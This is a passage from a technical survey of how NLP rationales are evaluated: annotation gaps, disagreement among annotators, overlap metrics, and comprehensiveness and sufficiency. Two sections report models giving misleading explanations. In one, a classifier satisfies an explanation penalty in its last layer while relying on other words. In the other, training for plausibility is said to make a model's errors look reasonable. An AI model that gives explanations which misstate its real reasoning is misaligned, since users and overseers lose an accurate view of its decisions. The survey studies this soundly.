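Thorne and colleagues thought complete annotation was infeasible and expected systems to lose precision when they found valid evidence that nobody had marked. They suggested having people check these apparent errors afterwards. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports such a check of the competing systems' output, with the new evidence added to the test set. This takes much less work than searching every document in advance, but it only finds evidence that at least one system has retrieved.

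Some recent projects automate the work. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes a training method that deletes the evidence for a claim, so any unmarked evidence left in the text could lead it to penalise a correct answer. The method therefore uses several language models to identify further evidence and keeps the sentences that most of them select. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a competition in checking climate claims against scientific abstracts, leaves its reference annotations incomplete. It scores an unmarked abstract by its similarity to the closest marked one and by how strongly it leads a trained model to the correct verdict.

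Such methods suit fact-checking, where the question is whether a sentence supports a claim. They would be riskier for producing the reference annotations used to measure plausibility. Those annotations are supposed to record what people find convincing, and models that make similar errors could all wrongly reject the same evidence.

### Evidence by absence

For some labels, even a thorough annotator can find no specific words to mark as evidence. Carton and colleagues studied a set of Wikipedia comments in which people had highlighted every personal attack. The highlights cover 35% of the text in attacking comments and less than 5% in the others. A comment such as "Thanks, I have fixed the date" is harmless because none of its words is an attack, and a reader has to check all of them to know that. An exhaustive rationale would therefore be the whole comment, which would be useless as a highlight.

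Neutral pairs in e-SNLI have a similar problem, because the first sentence lacks the information needed to decide whether the second is true. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend asking whether highlighting can explain a label before collecting any highlights for it. ERASER avoids one such case by leaving out FEVER's "not enough information" claims. The "no significant effect" label in Evidence Inference doesn't have this problem, because annotators can mark the sentence in the article that reports the lack of an effect.

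### Differences between groups of annotators

Low agreement can also mean that people find different evidence convincing. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected highlights on two sets of short reviews and 500 questions from CoS-E. The 744 annotators were divided into six groups by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). They chose their own answers before highlighting, and the analysis covered only the items that all six groups had answered the same way.

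The groups still marked different words. Young Black annotators agreed least with the others on the reviews, while older White annotators tended to agree more with everyone, particularly on CoS-E. Agreement was lower on CoS-E than on the reviews. For example, when asked where people stand in a line outside, an annotator who answers "bus depot" might highlight "people standing", "a line outside" or both.

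The highlights of 16 language models also matched some groups better than others, and on the reviews they usually matched older annotators better. On an overlap score from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.29, and the gap between a model's best- and worst-matched groups was modest, averaging 0.054. Only one person from each group annotated each item, so the results show average tendencies but can't separate group differences from individual ones on a particular item.

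Annotators also sometimes mark the same words but choose different labels. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts with three annotators each. They selected posts that every annotator considered harmful but that some labeled hateful and others merely offensive. Pairs of annotators who disagreed on the label had an average overlap of 0.586 in their highlights, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.568 for pairs who agreed. Some of the pairs who disagreed had marked exactly the same words. This suggests that they noticed the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. HateXplain has no data on the annotators' backgrounds, so the cause of these differences is unknown.

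If such differences are legitimate, a majority vote discards useful information. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared majority voting with keeping every word that anyone marked and with weighting words by how many people marked them. They conclude that these alternatives generally work better, but the results are uneven. One model's overlap with human highlights on HateXplain rose from 0.141 to 0.498 with weighted training. Another model's overlap fell from 0.716 to 0.429 or less on a Portuguese dataset whose two expert annotators agreed more closely.

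ERASER's released files don't allow the same comparison for its exhaustive film and BoolQ annotations. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that the ERASER team collected several sets of annotations for each of these documents but published only one.

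## Scoring plausibility by overlap with human rationales

ERASER measures plausibility by comparing the words a model selects with the words people marked. DeYoung and colleagues thought it too harsh to count a selected passage as correct only if it matched a human passage word for word, because adding or dropping one token usually leaves the meaning unchanged. For example, if an annotator marks "the pacing is miserable" and a model returns "pacing is miserable", the model has found the same evidence.

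ERASER proposed three measures that give models partial credit for partly matching human rationales. Intersection-over-union F1 (IOU F1) and token F1 are for models that select a definite set of tokens. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is for models that give every token an importance score.

### IOU F1 and token F1

Suppose people marked tokens 3–6 and 12–15 of a text, and a model selected tokens 4–7 and 14–17.

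Intersection over union (IOU), a measure from computer vision, is the number of tokens two spans share divided by the number they cover together. The first pair of spans shares tokens 4, 5 and 6 and covers tokens 3 to 7, so its IOU is 3/5, or 0.6. The second pair shares tokens 14 and 15 and covers tokens 12 to 17, so its IOU is 2/6, or about 0.33. ERASER counts a selected span as a match if its IOU with any human span is above 0.5, so the first span matches and the second doesn't.

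Precision is the share of the model's spans that match, and recall is the share of the human spans that the model matched. Both are 1/2 here. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The IOU F1 is therefore 0.5. If either precision or recall is very low, F1 is low too.

Token F1 uses the same formula but ignores where spans begin and end. The model selected eight tokens, and five of them are among the eight that people marked. Precision and recall are both 5/8, so token F1 is 0.625. It is higher than IOU F1 because it counts the two correct tokens in the second span.

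The two measures can differ much more than this. If a person marks a 12-word passage and the model selects every other word in it, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so token F1 is 0.67. But each selected word is a separate span with an IOU of 1/12, so IOU F1 is zero. Token F1 can also be the lower score. Suppose a person marks three two-word phrases and one 30-word passage, and the model selects exactly the three phrases but misses the passage. It matches three of the four spans, for an IOU F1 of 0.86, but only 6 of the 36 marked tokens, for a token F1 of 0.29.

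IOU F1 probably predicts better than token F1 whether a highlight will look right to a reader, since scattered words are hard to read. Token F1 penalizes a model less for drawing the boundaries in different places than people do.

Token F1 also depends on how researchers average it over a dataset. They can compute it for each text and take the mean (the macro average), or pool the tokens of all the texts first (the micro average). Suppose a model selects exactly the two words that people marked in one text. In another text, people marked 40 words and the model selects 40, but only 4 of them match. The macro average is 0.55 and the micro average is 0.14. The toolkit ferret, whose code for this measure follows ERASER's, offers both and uses the macro average by default.

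The name "IOU" also refers to different calculations. The toolkit *EvalxNLP* (2025) keeps ERASER's 0.5 threshold, but ferret uses no threshold and divides the number of tokens marked by both the model and the humans by the number marked by either. That would give 5/11, or 0.45, in the first example above. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) averages the best overlap for each span, which would give 0.47. The differences are small here, but a model whose spans all had an IOU of 0.45 would score zero with the threshold and 0.45 with the averaging method.

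### AUPRC for soft scores

A model that scores every token doesn't determine how many of them belong in the rationale, so researchers have to choose a number to compute token F1. Some use the length of the human rationale for each text, which gives the model information it wouldn't have in practice. AUPRC doesn't require this choice because it is calculated across all possible cut-offs.

Suppose a person marked two of the six tokens in a sentence, and the model ranks one of them first and the other third. Selecting only the top token gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Selecting the top two lowers the precision to 0.5, and selecting the top three gives a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve made by plotting precision against recall at each cut-off. A model that ranked both marked tokens above all the others would score 1.

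ferret joins the points with straight lines, so the area in this example is 0.79. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses average precision, a close relative that multiplies each precision by the rise in recall at that point and adds up the results. This gives 0.83 for the same ranking.

AUPRC doesn't measure whether the top tokens form a readable phrase, and it can give very different results from the other two measures. When Muscato and colleagues retrained one of their hate-speech models on every word that any annotator had marked, instead of only those chosen by majority vote, its IOU F1 more than tripled and its token F1 rose slightly from 0.504 to 0.534, but its AUPRC fell from 0.745 to 0.239.

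### Sentences against words

All three measures depend on people and models selecting units of similar size. In the FEVER example about the Eiffel Tower, a model that selects only the decisive date from the marked sentence, "The tower opened to the public in 1889", has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/8, so its token F1 is 0.22. Its IOU is also 1/8, far below the threshold. AUPRC has the same problem, since a full score requires the model to rank "the" and "to" in this sentence above every word outside it.

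The mismatch also occurs when the model selects longer spans than the annotator. If an annotator marks two words in a film review and the model can only return whole sentences, a 20-word sentence that contains both words has a token F1 of 0.18 and an IOU of 0.1. DeYoung and colleagues suspected that one of their own models performed worse because it could only select whole sentences.

One could count a sentence as found if the model selects any word in it. This would be fairer to the model that chose "1889", but it would give the same credit to a model that chose "the". Comparing only models that select units of the same size seems safer.

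### Several valid rationales

In the fishing village review, either "the pacing is miserable" or "the ending makes no sense" is a valid rationale. But if a person marks both and a model selects only the first, the model's IOU F1 is 0.67 and its token F1 is 0.62. If the person marks only the second, the model scores zero on both.

Exhaustive annotation helps with the second case but makes the first more common. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting several explanations for each example, because a dataset with only one can unfairly penalise a model for giving another good one. Researchers could then score a model against each person's rationale and keep the best result. That result is never lower than the score against any one of the rationales, so it isn't comparable with scores against a single reference.

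It also helps to know how well people agree with each other on the same task. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, had three people highlight evidence for and against claims about climate change. One claim was that the polar bear population had been growing, without specifying when or where, and some of the evidence mentioned bears without saying which kind. The annotators' average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was only 0.36. A model that scored 0.36 would agree with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

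### Agreement by chance

A model can get a respectable token F1 on some datasets by selecting all of the text. Its recall is then 1 and its precision is m, the share of the text that people marked, so its token F1 is 2m/(1 + m). This is about 0.43 for e-SNLI and less than 0.03 for Evidence Inference.

People marked about 19% of the text in the exhaustively annotated film reviews, so a program that highlights the whole review would have a token F1 of 0.32. One of ERASER's first models had a token F1 of 0.322 on the film reviews and an IOU F1 of 0.012. The comparison is rough because the 19% comes from 50 validation reviews, but the token F1 gives little reason to think that this model was any better than that program.

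AUPRC has the same problem. When DeYoung and colleagues gave tokens random scores, AUPRC was 0.014 on Evidence Inference and 0.594 on CoS-E. A result of 0.6 would therefore be excellent on Evidence Inference but barely better than random on CoS-E. The CoS-E figure is surprisingly high, given that people marked only about 27% of the text. Perhaps the scoring left out the answer choices, where people had marked nothing.

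Brandl and Eberle use kappa instead of F1 because F1 ignores chance and tends to be higher when people mark close to half of the text. In the first example above, token F1 is 0.625 however long the text is. Kappa is 0.38 if the text has 20 tokens and 0.61 if it has 200, because matching five of the eight marked tokens by chance is much less likely in the longer text. On short English film reviews, the rationales of four language models mostly had a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 with the human ones.

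Kappa treats each token separately, whereas people usually mark runs of words. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) estimates chance agreement for whole spans, which depends on the length of the text and the number and length of the spans. A simpler precaution is to report what a random selection of the same size would score, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does.

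### What a high score shows

A score well above chance shows that the model's rationales resemble what these annotators marked under these instructions. DeYoung and colleagues say that agreement doesn't establish whether the model relied on those words.

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) shows that an explanation can match human highlights much more closely than the classifier's actual use of words does. Ferreira and colleagues trained a classifier on sentences from film reviews and penalised it whenever the attention weights in its last layer differed from the human highlights. On a ranking score with a maximum of 100, agreement between these weights and the highlights rose from 35.6 to 78.6. If the classifier had come to rely on the highlighted words, other measures of word importance should also have moved closer to the highlights.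 Agreement rose only from 59.0 to 64.5 for one of these measures and stayed at about 58 for another. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to satisfy the penalty in its last layer while the lower layers continued to use other words.

They then enforced a much closer match, using a method that combines attention across all the layers. This time the other importance scores moved towards the human highlights too, one of them to 87.9. But making the classifier rely more on the words people preferred lowered its F1 on the task from 93.0 to 90.8.

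A low score is just as ambiguous, because it can mean either that the explanation is poor or that it accurately describes a model that doesn't work the way people do. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that agreement measures are unfair to accurate explanations of such models. For example, the rationale "village" from the first section would score zero, even though it correctly exposed a flaw in the model.

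An overlap score is harder to interpret when it averages over right and wrong predictions. Human rationales support the correct label, so if a model calls a negative review positive, a faithful rationale might well consist of the praise that misled it. Agreement with the human rationale would then be a bad sign. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that tests of faithfulness shouldn't use human reference answers at all, partly because explanations are needed for wrong predictions as much as for right ones. Brandl and Eberle avoid the problem in their film-review test by asking for a rationale only after a correct answer.

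### Should agreement with people be a goal?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility should not be a goal. People who ask for an explanation want to understand how the model reached its decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. Training a model to give plausible explanations rewards it for persuading them anyway. Because such explanations can make the model's errors look reasonable, Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

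This is a strong objection to training for plausibility, but a weaker one to measuring it. It matters whether users can understand the rationales a system shows them, and *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) considers plausibility a precondition for that. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) gives a more practical reason: clinicians check a system's decisions and look for errors by judging whether its explanations are plausible. If a program diagnoses a tumour and highlights healthy tissue, the doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

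That check works only if the highlight is faithful, and it fails if the developers have trained the program to highlight whatever a doctor would. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves expect users to judge whether a model's steps are plausible once they understand what those steps were. It therefore seems reasonable to use agreement scores to choose among methods that have already done well on faithfulness, but risky to use them alone.

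The annotators should also resemble the eventual users. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that technical language may convince a layperson even though a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning behind it. For a tool meant for doctors, agreement with the medical experts who annotated Evidence Inference would be more relevant than agreement with crowd workers.

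## Scoring faithfulness by erasing words

To test whether a model relied on a rationale, ERASER runs the model again on two altered versions of the text, one without the rationale and one containing only the rationale. If the model relied on those words, its confidence should fall on the first version and stay about the same on the second.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let x be the text, r the rationale and m(x)ⱼ the probability that the model gives to class j, where j is the answer it picked for the full text. DeYoung and colleagues define the two scores as

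- comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ
- sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Both scores measure how much the model's confidence in its prediction drops. A large drop is good for comprehensiveness, because it suggests that the deleted words influenced the prediction. A small drop is good for sufficiency, because it means that the rationale alone leads to nearly the same prediction. Confusingly, a high sufficiency score means that the rationale was insufficient.

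In the fishing village review from the first section, deleting "village" lowers the model's confidence from 0.93 to 0.55, so the comprehensiveness of that rationale is 0.38. Deleting "the pacing is miserable" doesn't change the confidence, so its comprehensiveness is 0. If the model's confidence were 0.85 when given only the word "village", the sufficiency of "village" would be 0.08.

Class j is the model's answer on the full input, whether or not it is correct, and it stays the same even if the model answers differently once words are erased. The scores therefore also work for wrong predictions, where a human rationale for the correct label is a poor reference.

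Either score can fall below zero. Suppose a model classifies the review "A dreadful script, but a superb cast" as negative with a confidence of 0.70, and its confidence rises to 0.95 when "superb cast" is erased. As a rationale, "superb cast" has a comprehensiveness of −0.25. DeYoung and colleagues call such a result counter-intuitive, because deleting the reason for a prediction shouldn't make the model more confident in it. One possible cause is that the method for choosing rationales measures how strongly a word affects the output but not whether the word counts for or against the prediction. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out that a common gradient-based score for image pixels has the same limitation.

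A negative sufficiency score is less odd. If the model reads only "A dreadful script" and its confidence is 0.95, sufficiency is −0.25, because the praise that lowered its confidence is gone. This score isn't obviously better than 0, because the rationale supports the answer very well but leaves out praise that affected the prediction on the full text. ERASER's rule that lower is better still ranks −0.25 ahead of 0. The code of ferret also treats lower scores as better, yet lists 0 as the best possible value.

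Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, avoid the question by counting every negative fall as 0. For sufficiency, they also subtract the fall from 1, so a higher score is better. They then rescale both scores. A sufficiency score of 0.1 would be good in ERASER but poor in their paper.

### Redundant words and words that work together

Two invented reviews show what each score can miss. In the first, either "dull" or "dreary" is enough for the model to call the review negative. Its confidence is 0.90 if at least one of them remains and 0.50 if both are erased. In the second, its confidence is 0.90 if the whole phrase "fell flat" remains and 0.50 if either word is erased.

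| Rationale | "dull", "dreary": one word is enough | "fell flat": both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two words | comprehensiveness 0, sufficiency 0 | comprehensiveness 0.40, sufficiency 0.40 |
| Both words | comprehensiveness 0.40, sufficiency 0 | comprehensiveness 0.40, sufficiency 0 |
| A word the model ignores | comprehensiveness 0, sufficiency 0.40 | comprehensiveness 0, sufficiency 0.40 |

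In the first review, "dull" gets the same comprehensiveness score as a word the model ignores, because "dreary" keeps the model's confidence up when "dull" is deleted. In the second, "flat" scores as well as the whole phrase, because deleting it lowers the confidence as much as deleting both words. Sufficiency has the reverse problem, since "dull" scores as well as the complete pair and "flat" scores no better than an ignored word. Together, the two scores distinguish all three rationales in both reviews, which is a good reason to report both.

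Neither score penalises long rationales. If the rationale is the entire review, deleting it leaves an empty text, and keeping only the rationale leaves the review unchanged. In these examples, the whole review would therefore get a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0, the same as the ideal two-word rationale. The scores are only useful for comparing rationales of similar length.

The two scores can also rank two equally long rationales in opposite orders. Suppose a review contains both "fell flat" and "wears thin", and the model's confidence stays at 0.90 as long as at least one of these phrases is intact. The rationale "fell flat" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, because deleting it leaves "wears thin" intact. The rationale "flat, thin" has a better comprehensiveness of 0.40, because deleting it breaks both phrases, but a worse sufficiency,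 also 0.40, because it contains neither phrase in full.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible. They argue that neither score is wrong, because a highlight can be interpreted as different claims about the model. One reader may take it to mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, and another that those words are enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency the second, so the choice between them should depend on what people will use the highlight for.

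Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the notice may not leave out any principal reason. If there were two reasons for a model's refusal, each enough on its own, a notice naming only one would have perfect sufficiency but still break this rule. Comprehensiveness seems the better guide here, since it would be 0 for that notice.

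### Why ERASER exempts hard-selection models

DeYoung and colleagues don't apply the formulas to hard-selection models, even though these models provide the definite set of words that the formulas assume. They consider such models "inherently faithful" because the part that makes the prediction receives only the selected words. For these models, they report task performance and agreement with human rationales.

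Even when given the full text, the model predicts from the rationale alone, so giving the predictor the rationale again would produce a sufficiency of 0, whatever the rationale contained. Comprehensiveness is harder to define, because if researchers delete the rationale and run the whole model again, the selector will pick other words and the result will depend on those words.

DeYoung and colleagues add that the exemption assumes that the selecting and predicting parts are independent. In a toy example from Yu and colleagues, where the position of the selected word indicates the label, the rationale is faithful to the predictor but doesn't show how the selector reached the label. Giving the two parts separate parameters doesn't prevent this if they are trained together.

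The exemption also limits what ERASER can compare. For example, it doesn't provide faithfulness scores for both hard-selection models and standard classifiers explained by LIME, so researchers can't use its scores to tell which is more faithful.

### From importance scores to a rationale

In practice, ERASER uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency for soft scoring. To turn the importance scores into a rationale that can be deleted, DeYoung and colleagues take the k_d highest-scoring tokens, where k_d is the average length of the human rationales in dataset d (about 7 tokens for CoS-E and 110 for BoolQ).

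This method needs only three predictions per text: one for the full text, one without the top tokens and one with only those tokens. DeYoung and colleagues contrast it with measures that require a calculation for every token, such as comparing the importance scores with the effect of deleting each token separately. For an average article in Evidence Inference, that would take more than 4,700 predictions. Deleting tokens one at a time would also miss redundant evidence that deleting a group can catch, since removing "dull" or "dreary" alone has no effect.

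But k_d makes a faithfulness score depend on how much text people highlighted, which has nothing to do with the model. On the validation film reviews, ordinary annotators marked about 50 tokens per review, and annotators told to mark all the supporting evidence marked about 150. Switching to the second set would triple k_d. The same model with the same importance scores would then probably score higher on comprehensiveness, because the test would delete more text.

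*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) raises two further problems. The average rationale length can't be calculated for a dataset without human rationales, and scores aren't comparable across datasets because k_d differs between them.

### Averaging over several lengths

DeYoung and colleagues also propose a version that doesn't depend on a single rationale length. They took the idea from Samek and colleagues, who evaluated heatmaps that colour the parts of an image by their importance to a classifier. Samek and colleagues removed regions of the image in order of importance and recorded how the classifier's output changed. If the heatmap is good, the classifier's score should fall quickly.

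For text, ERASER deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and calls these groups bins. Each bin includes the smaller ones. The average fall in confidence is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σₖ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x without rₖ)ⱼ], for k = 0 to |B|

Here |B| is the number of bins, which is five, and rₖ contains the tokens up to and including bin k. The sum starts at k = 0, where the rationale is empty, so it has six terms. AOPC sufficiency is computed the same way, except that the model receives only rₖ.

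Suppose a model's confidence in its answer is 0.90, and it changes as follows:

| Tokens in the rationale | Confidence without them | Fall | Confidence with only them | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Top 1% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Top 5% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Top 10% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Top 20% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Top 50% | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
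| Sum | | 1.57 | | 1.16 |
| Sum divided by six | | 0.26 | | 0.19 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.26 and sufficiency is 0.19. If the researchers had used a single length, comprehensiveness could have been as low as 0.02 or as high as 0.70, depending on which row they chose.

The empty bin noticeably changes both scores. Deleting nothing can't lower the confidence, so the bin always adds 0 to the comprehensiveness sum while raising the divisor from five to six. Without it, comprehensiveness would be 0.31 instead of 0.26. For sufficiency, the bin's term is the fall in confidence on an empty text, 0.40 here. Without it, sufficiency would be 0.15 instead of 0.19.

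ferret leaves the empty bin out and averages only over the lengths that the user specifies. The formula that Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) give in *Normalized AOPC* also starts with the first deleted token. For one model on one set of texts, the choice doesn't affect which explanation method comes first, because the empty bin contributes the same amount to every method's total. It does matter when someone compares a new result with a published one. A method could appear to gain a fifth in comprehensiveness only because the program divided by five.

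The scores also depend on the choice of bins. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) uses ten steps, from 10% to 100% of the tokens that contribute positively to the prediction. Three of ERASER's five bins contain 10% of the text or less, so ERASER gives more weight to ranking a few decisive words near the top.

Percentages also behave differently on short and long texts. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI usually have far fewer than 100 tokens, so 1% of a pair is less than one token. A program has to round this to zero or one, and neighbouring bins can end up identical. ferret skips a bin if it contains the same tokens as the previous one. In an average Evidence Inference article, the top 1% is 48 tokens, about as long as the human rationale, and the top 50% is nearly 2,400. In the worked example, the 50% bin accounts for almost half of the total fall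 in confidence, although few readers would want a highlight that long.

An average also doesn't show how the confidence fell. If the five falls had been 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.32, comprehensiveness would still be 0.26, but nearly all the decisive words would be in the top 1%, and a very short highlight would be enough. AOPC evaluates a method's ranking of the tokens. Researchers who want to evaluate the highlight that a user will see need the score at that highlight's length.

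To show how redundancy and interaction affect AOPC, Edin and colleagues built two toy models, each with four inputs that can stand for words. In both models, the first pair of words contributes 0.7 to the output and the second pair 0.3. One model counts a pair if at least one of its words is present (an OR rule), and the other only if both are (an AND rule). They removed the words one at a time, in every possible order.

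Under the OR rule, removing the first word has no effect. The best order for comprehensiveness gives falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, which average 0.6. Under the AND rule, removing one word from the first pair gives a fall of 0.7, and the best average is 0.925. For sufficiency, where lower is better, the OR model's best score is 0.325 and the AND model's is 0.65.

No explanation method can exceed these limits. A comprehensiveness of 0.6 is the best possible score on the OR model, but even the worst possible order gets 0.65 on the AND model. Edin and colleagues therefore propose rescaling the scores.

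### One length for every text

Neither k_d nor a fixed percentage suits every text. Suppose k_d is 50 tokens for film reviews. If the model bases its answer on three tokens of a review, a 50-token rationale will include 47 that it didn't use, and these won't lower either score. If the evidence in another review is spread over 120 tokens, deleting the top 50 may leave the model's confidence almost unchanged, giving even a perfect ranking a low comprehensiveness score.

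Researchers haven't settled on a better number. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) lists earlier choices ranging from one or two tokens to a quarter of the average input length. It points out that too small a number leaves out important tokens, while too large a number adds unimportant ones and makes explanation methods look more alike than they are.

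Chrysostomou and Aletras choose a separate rationale length for each text. Their method ranks the tokens by importance, then masks the top token, the top two, and so on up to a limit, measuring how much the model's probabilities across all classes change each time. It selects the length that produces the largest change. The limit was 20% of the text on three datasets and 10% on the abstracts of Evidence Inference articles. Trying every length is slow, so they increased the length in steps of 2% of the text, which made the search about seven times faster on long documents.

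The resulting rationales were shorter than rationales fixed at the length limit, averaging 16% of the text for film-review sentences and news articles, 15% for MultiRC and 7% for Evidence Inference. Chrysostomou and Aletras report 48 comparisons, covering six scoring methods, four datasets, and rationales made of either separate tokens or one continuous span. To one decimal place, comprehensiveness rose in 25 comparisons, stayed the same in 13 and fell in 10. It never rose on the film-review sentences, which average 18 words. Sufficiency got worse in 42 of the 48, usually by 10% to 30%.

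The rise in comprehensiveness is weak evidence that the new lengths are more faithful, because the method picks the length at which erasing the rationale changes the output most, and comprehensiveness measures almost the same thing. The fixed length was also among the candidates, so the falls in comprehensiveness are more surprising than the rises. Sufficiency is a more independent test, but longer rationales tend to score better on it, and the new rationales were shorter. Comparing them with fixed-length rationales of the same average length, say 16% against 16%, would be more informative than comparing 16% against 20%.

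Choosing the scoring method for each text had a larger effect than choosing the rationale length. On MultiRC, with rationales made of separate tokens, the best single method at a fixed length had a comprehensiveness of 0.42. Choosing the length for each text raised this to 0.46, choosing the scoring method raised it to 0.59, and choosing both raised it to 0.62. The same objection applies here, since these choices were also made by selecting the option that changed the output most.

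One of their examples shows that a shorter rationale can have a benefit the scores don't measure. A trial compared two treatments by their Lenke scores, which grade how well a bone graft has fused. One treatment did better after 3 and 6 months, but there was no difference after 12. When asked about the result at 12 months, the model wrongly answered that there was a significant increase. The fixed-length rationale included the statement that there was no difference, so a reader would wonder how the model had gone wrong. The shorter one ended with the early results, which probably misled the model. Both rationales got perfect scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

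Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, choose the length without erasing anything, which avoids the circularity. They select every token whose importance score is above the sentence average and higher than both its neighbours' scores. On e-SNLI, this selected an average of 4.5 tokens with one scoring method and 7.3 with another, while people highlighted about 4.

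Kamp and colleagues tested whether the new lengths made explanation methods agree more with each other and with people, but not whether they made the rationales more faithful. Two of the six scoring methods benefited most, and the gain over using four tokens for every sentence was small. Their rule also can't select two neighbouring tokens, because each would have to be more important than the other, so it could select "fell" or "flat" but never the phrase "fell flat".

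## What the first models scored

DeYoung and colleagues published results in the November 2019 preprint and again in the final version of July 2020, which added LIME and random scores and reran several models. They meant these results as a starting point for other researchers, and newer systems have since outscored many of them. The results still matter because they showed early on how much a score can depend on the set-up rather than the quality of the rationales.

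### Three models that select a rationale

Three of the models use hard selection, so each has a selector and a predictor.

The joint model follows Lei and colleagues' 2016 design but uses BERT in both the selector and the predictor. The selector gives every token a probability of being chosen. Because a token is either selected or not, the training program can't calculate how a slightly different selection would have changed the error. It therefore samples selections, checks how well the predictor does with each, and makes the successful ones more likely. This method needs only the labels. DeYoung and colleagues also trained a variant with an added penalty whenever the selector's probabilities differed from the human marks.

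The sentence pipeline comes from Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*. Its first stage picks sentences and its second predicts the label from them. The stages are trained separately, which requires human rationales. The second stage trains on the sentences that people marked rather than those the first stage picks, so its training doesn't include the wrong sentences it will sometimes receive in use.

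BERT-to-BERT is the same pipeline with a BERT network in each stage. The original uses a smaller recurrent network, which processes words in order, and ready-made word vectors. These vectors represent a word the same way wherever it occurs, whereas BERT takes context into account.

The table gives the preprint's results. The first number in each cell is the task score, which is accuracy for CoS-E and the average F1 across the labels for the other datasets. The second is IOU F1, the measure of agreement with the passages people marked. A dash means the preprint has no result.

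| Dataset | Joint model, with human rationales | Joint model, labels only | Sentence pipeline | BERT-to-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | – | – | 0.475 / 0.094 | 0.700 / 0.491 |
| BoolQ | – | – | 0.474 / 0.047 | 0.571 / 0.057 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.914 / 0.124 | 0.920 / 0.012 | 0.738 / 0.057 | 0.864 / 0.067 |
| FEVER | – | – | 0.687 / 0.571 | 0.850 / 0.817 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 / 0.271 | 0.652 / 0.000 | 0.592 / 0.151 | 0.610 / 0.419 |
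| CoS-E | 0.477 / 0.255 | 0.476 / 0.000 | – | – |
| e-SNLI | 0.917 / 0.693 | 0.903 / 0.261 | – | – |

In the final version, BERT-to-BERT's IOU F1 was 0.835 on FEVER, 0.052 on BoolQ and 0.075 on the film reviews. These numbers differ from the preprint's by 0.005 to 0.018, so a gap of 0.01 between two models probably doesn't mean much.

### Why one model could score 0.8 and 0.05

BERT-to-BERT can only select whole sentences, which suits FEVER because the passages its annotators marked are close to a sentence in length. They average about 31 tokens, and sentences average about 27.

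In BoolQ, a sentence averages about 20 tokens and the marked passage about 110, so a single sentence from the right passage would have an IOU of less than 0.2. A match requires more than 0.5, so the model would have to pick about three neighbouring sentences to get any credit. The exhaustively annotated film reviews have about 12 marked passages each. A model that picked one sentence and matched one of these passages would have an IOU F1 of about 0.15 for that review.

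The mismatch explains only part of the low score. Token F1 gives credit for partial overlap, so a correct 20-token sentence from a 110-token passage would still score about 0.3. BERT-to-BERT's token F1 on BoolQ was 0.143, so it must often have picked sentences from the wrong part of the article.

BERT-to-BERT's results support the view of DeYoung and colleagues that no existing design suited all seven datasets. But some results are missing from the table because the team didn't have the computing power to run the BERT version of the joint model on the larger datasets, or because they left out the sentence pipeline where rationales are only a few words long. For the final version of the paper, they ran the joint model on Evidence Inference, BoolQ and FEVER with fixed word vectors instead of BERT. A low score for the joint model on these datasets may therefore be due to the weaker word representations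 rather than the design.

The two pipelines share a two-stage design, but replacing the older networks with BERT raised the task score on Evidence Inference from 0.475 to 0.700 and the IOU F1 from 0.094 to 0.491. DeYoung and colleagues note that the joint model consistently beat the sentence pipeline, but in the preprint only one of those two models used BERT.

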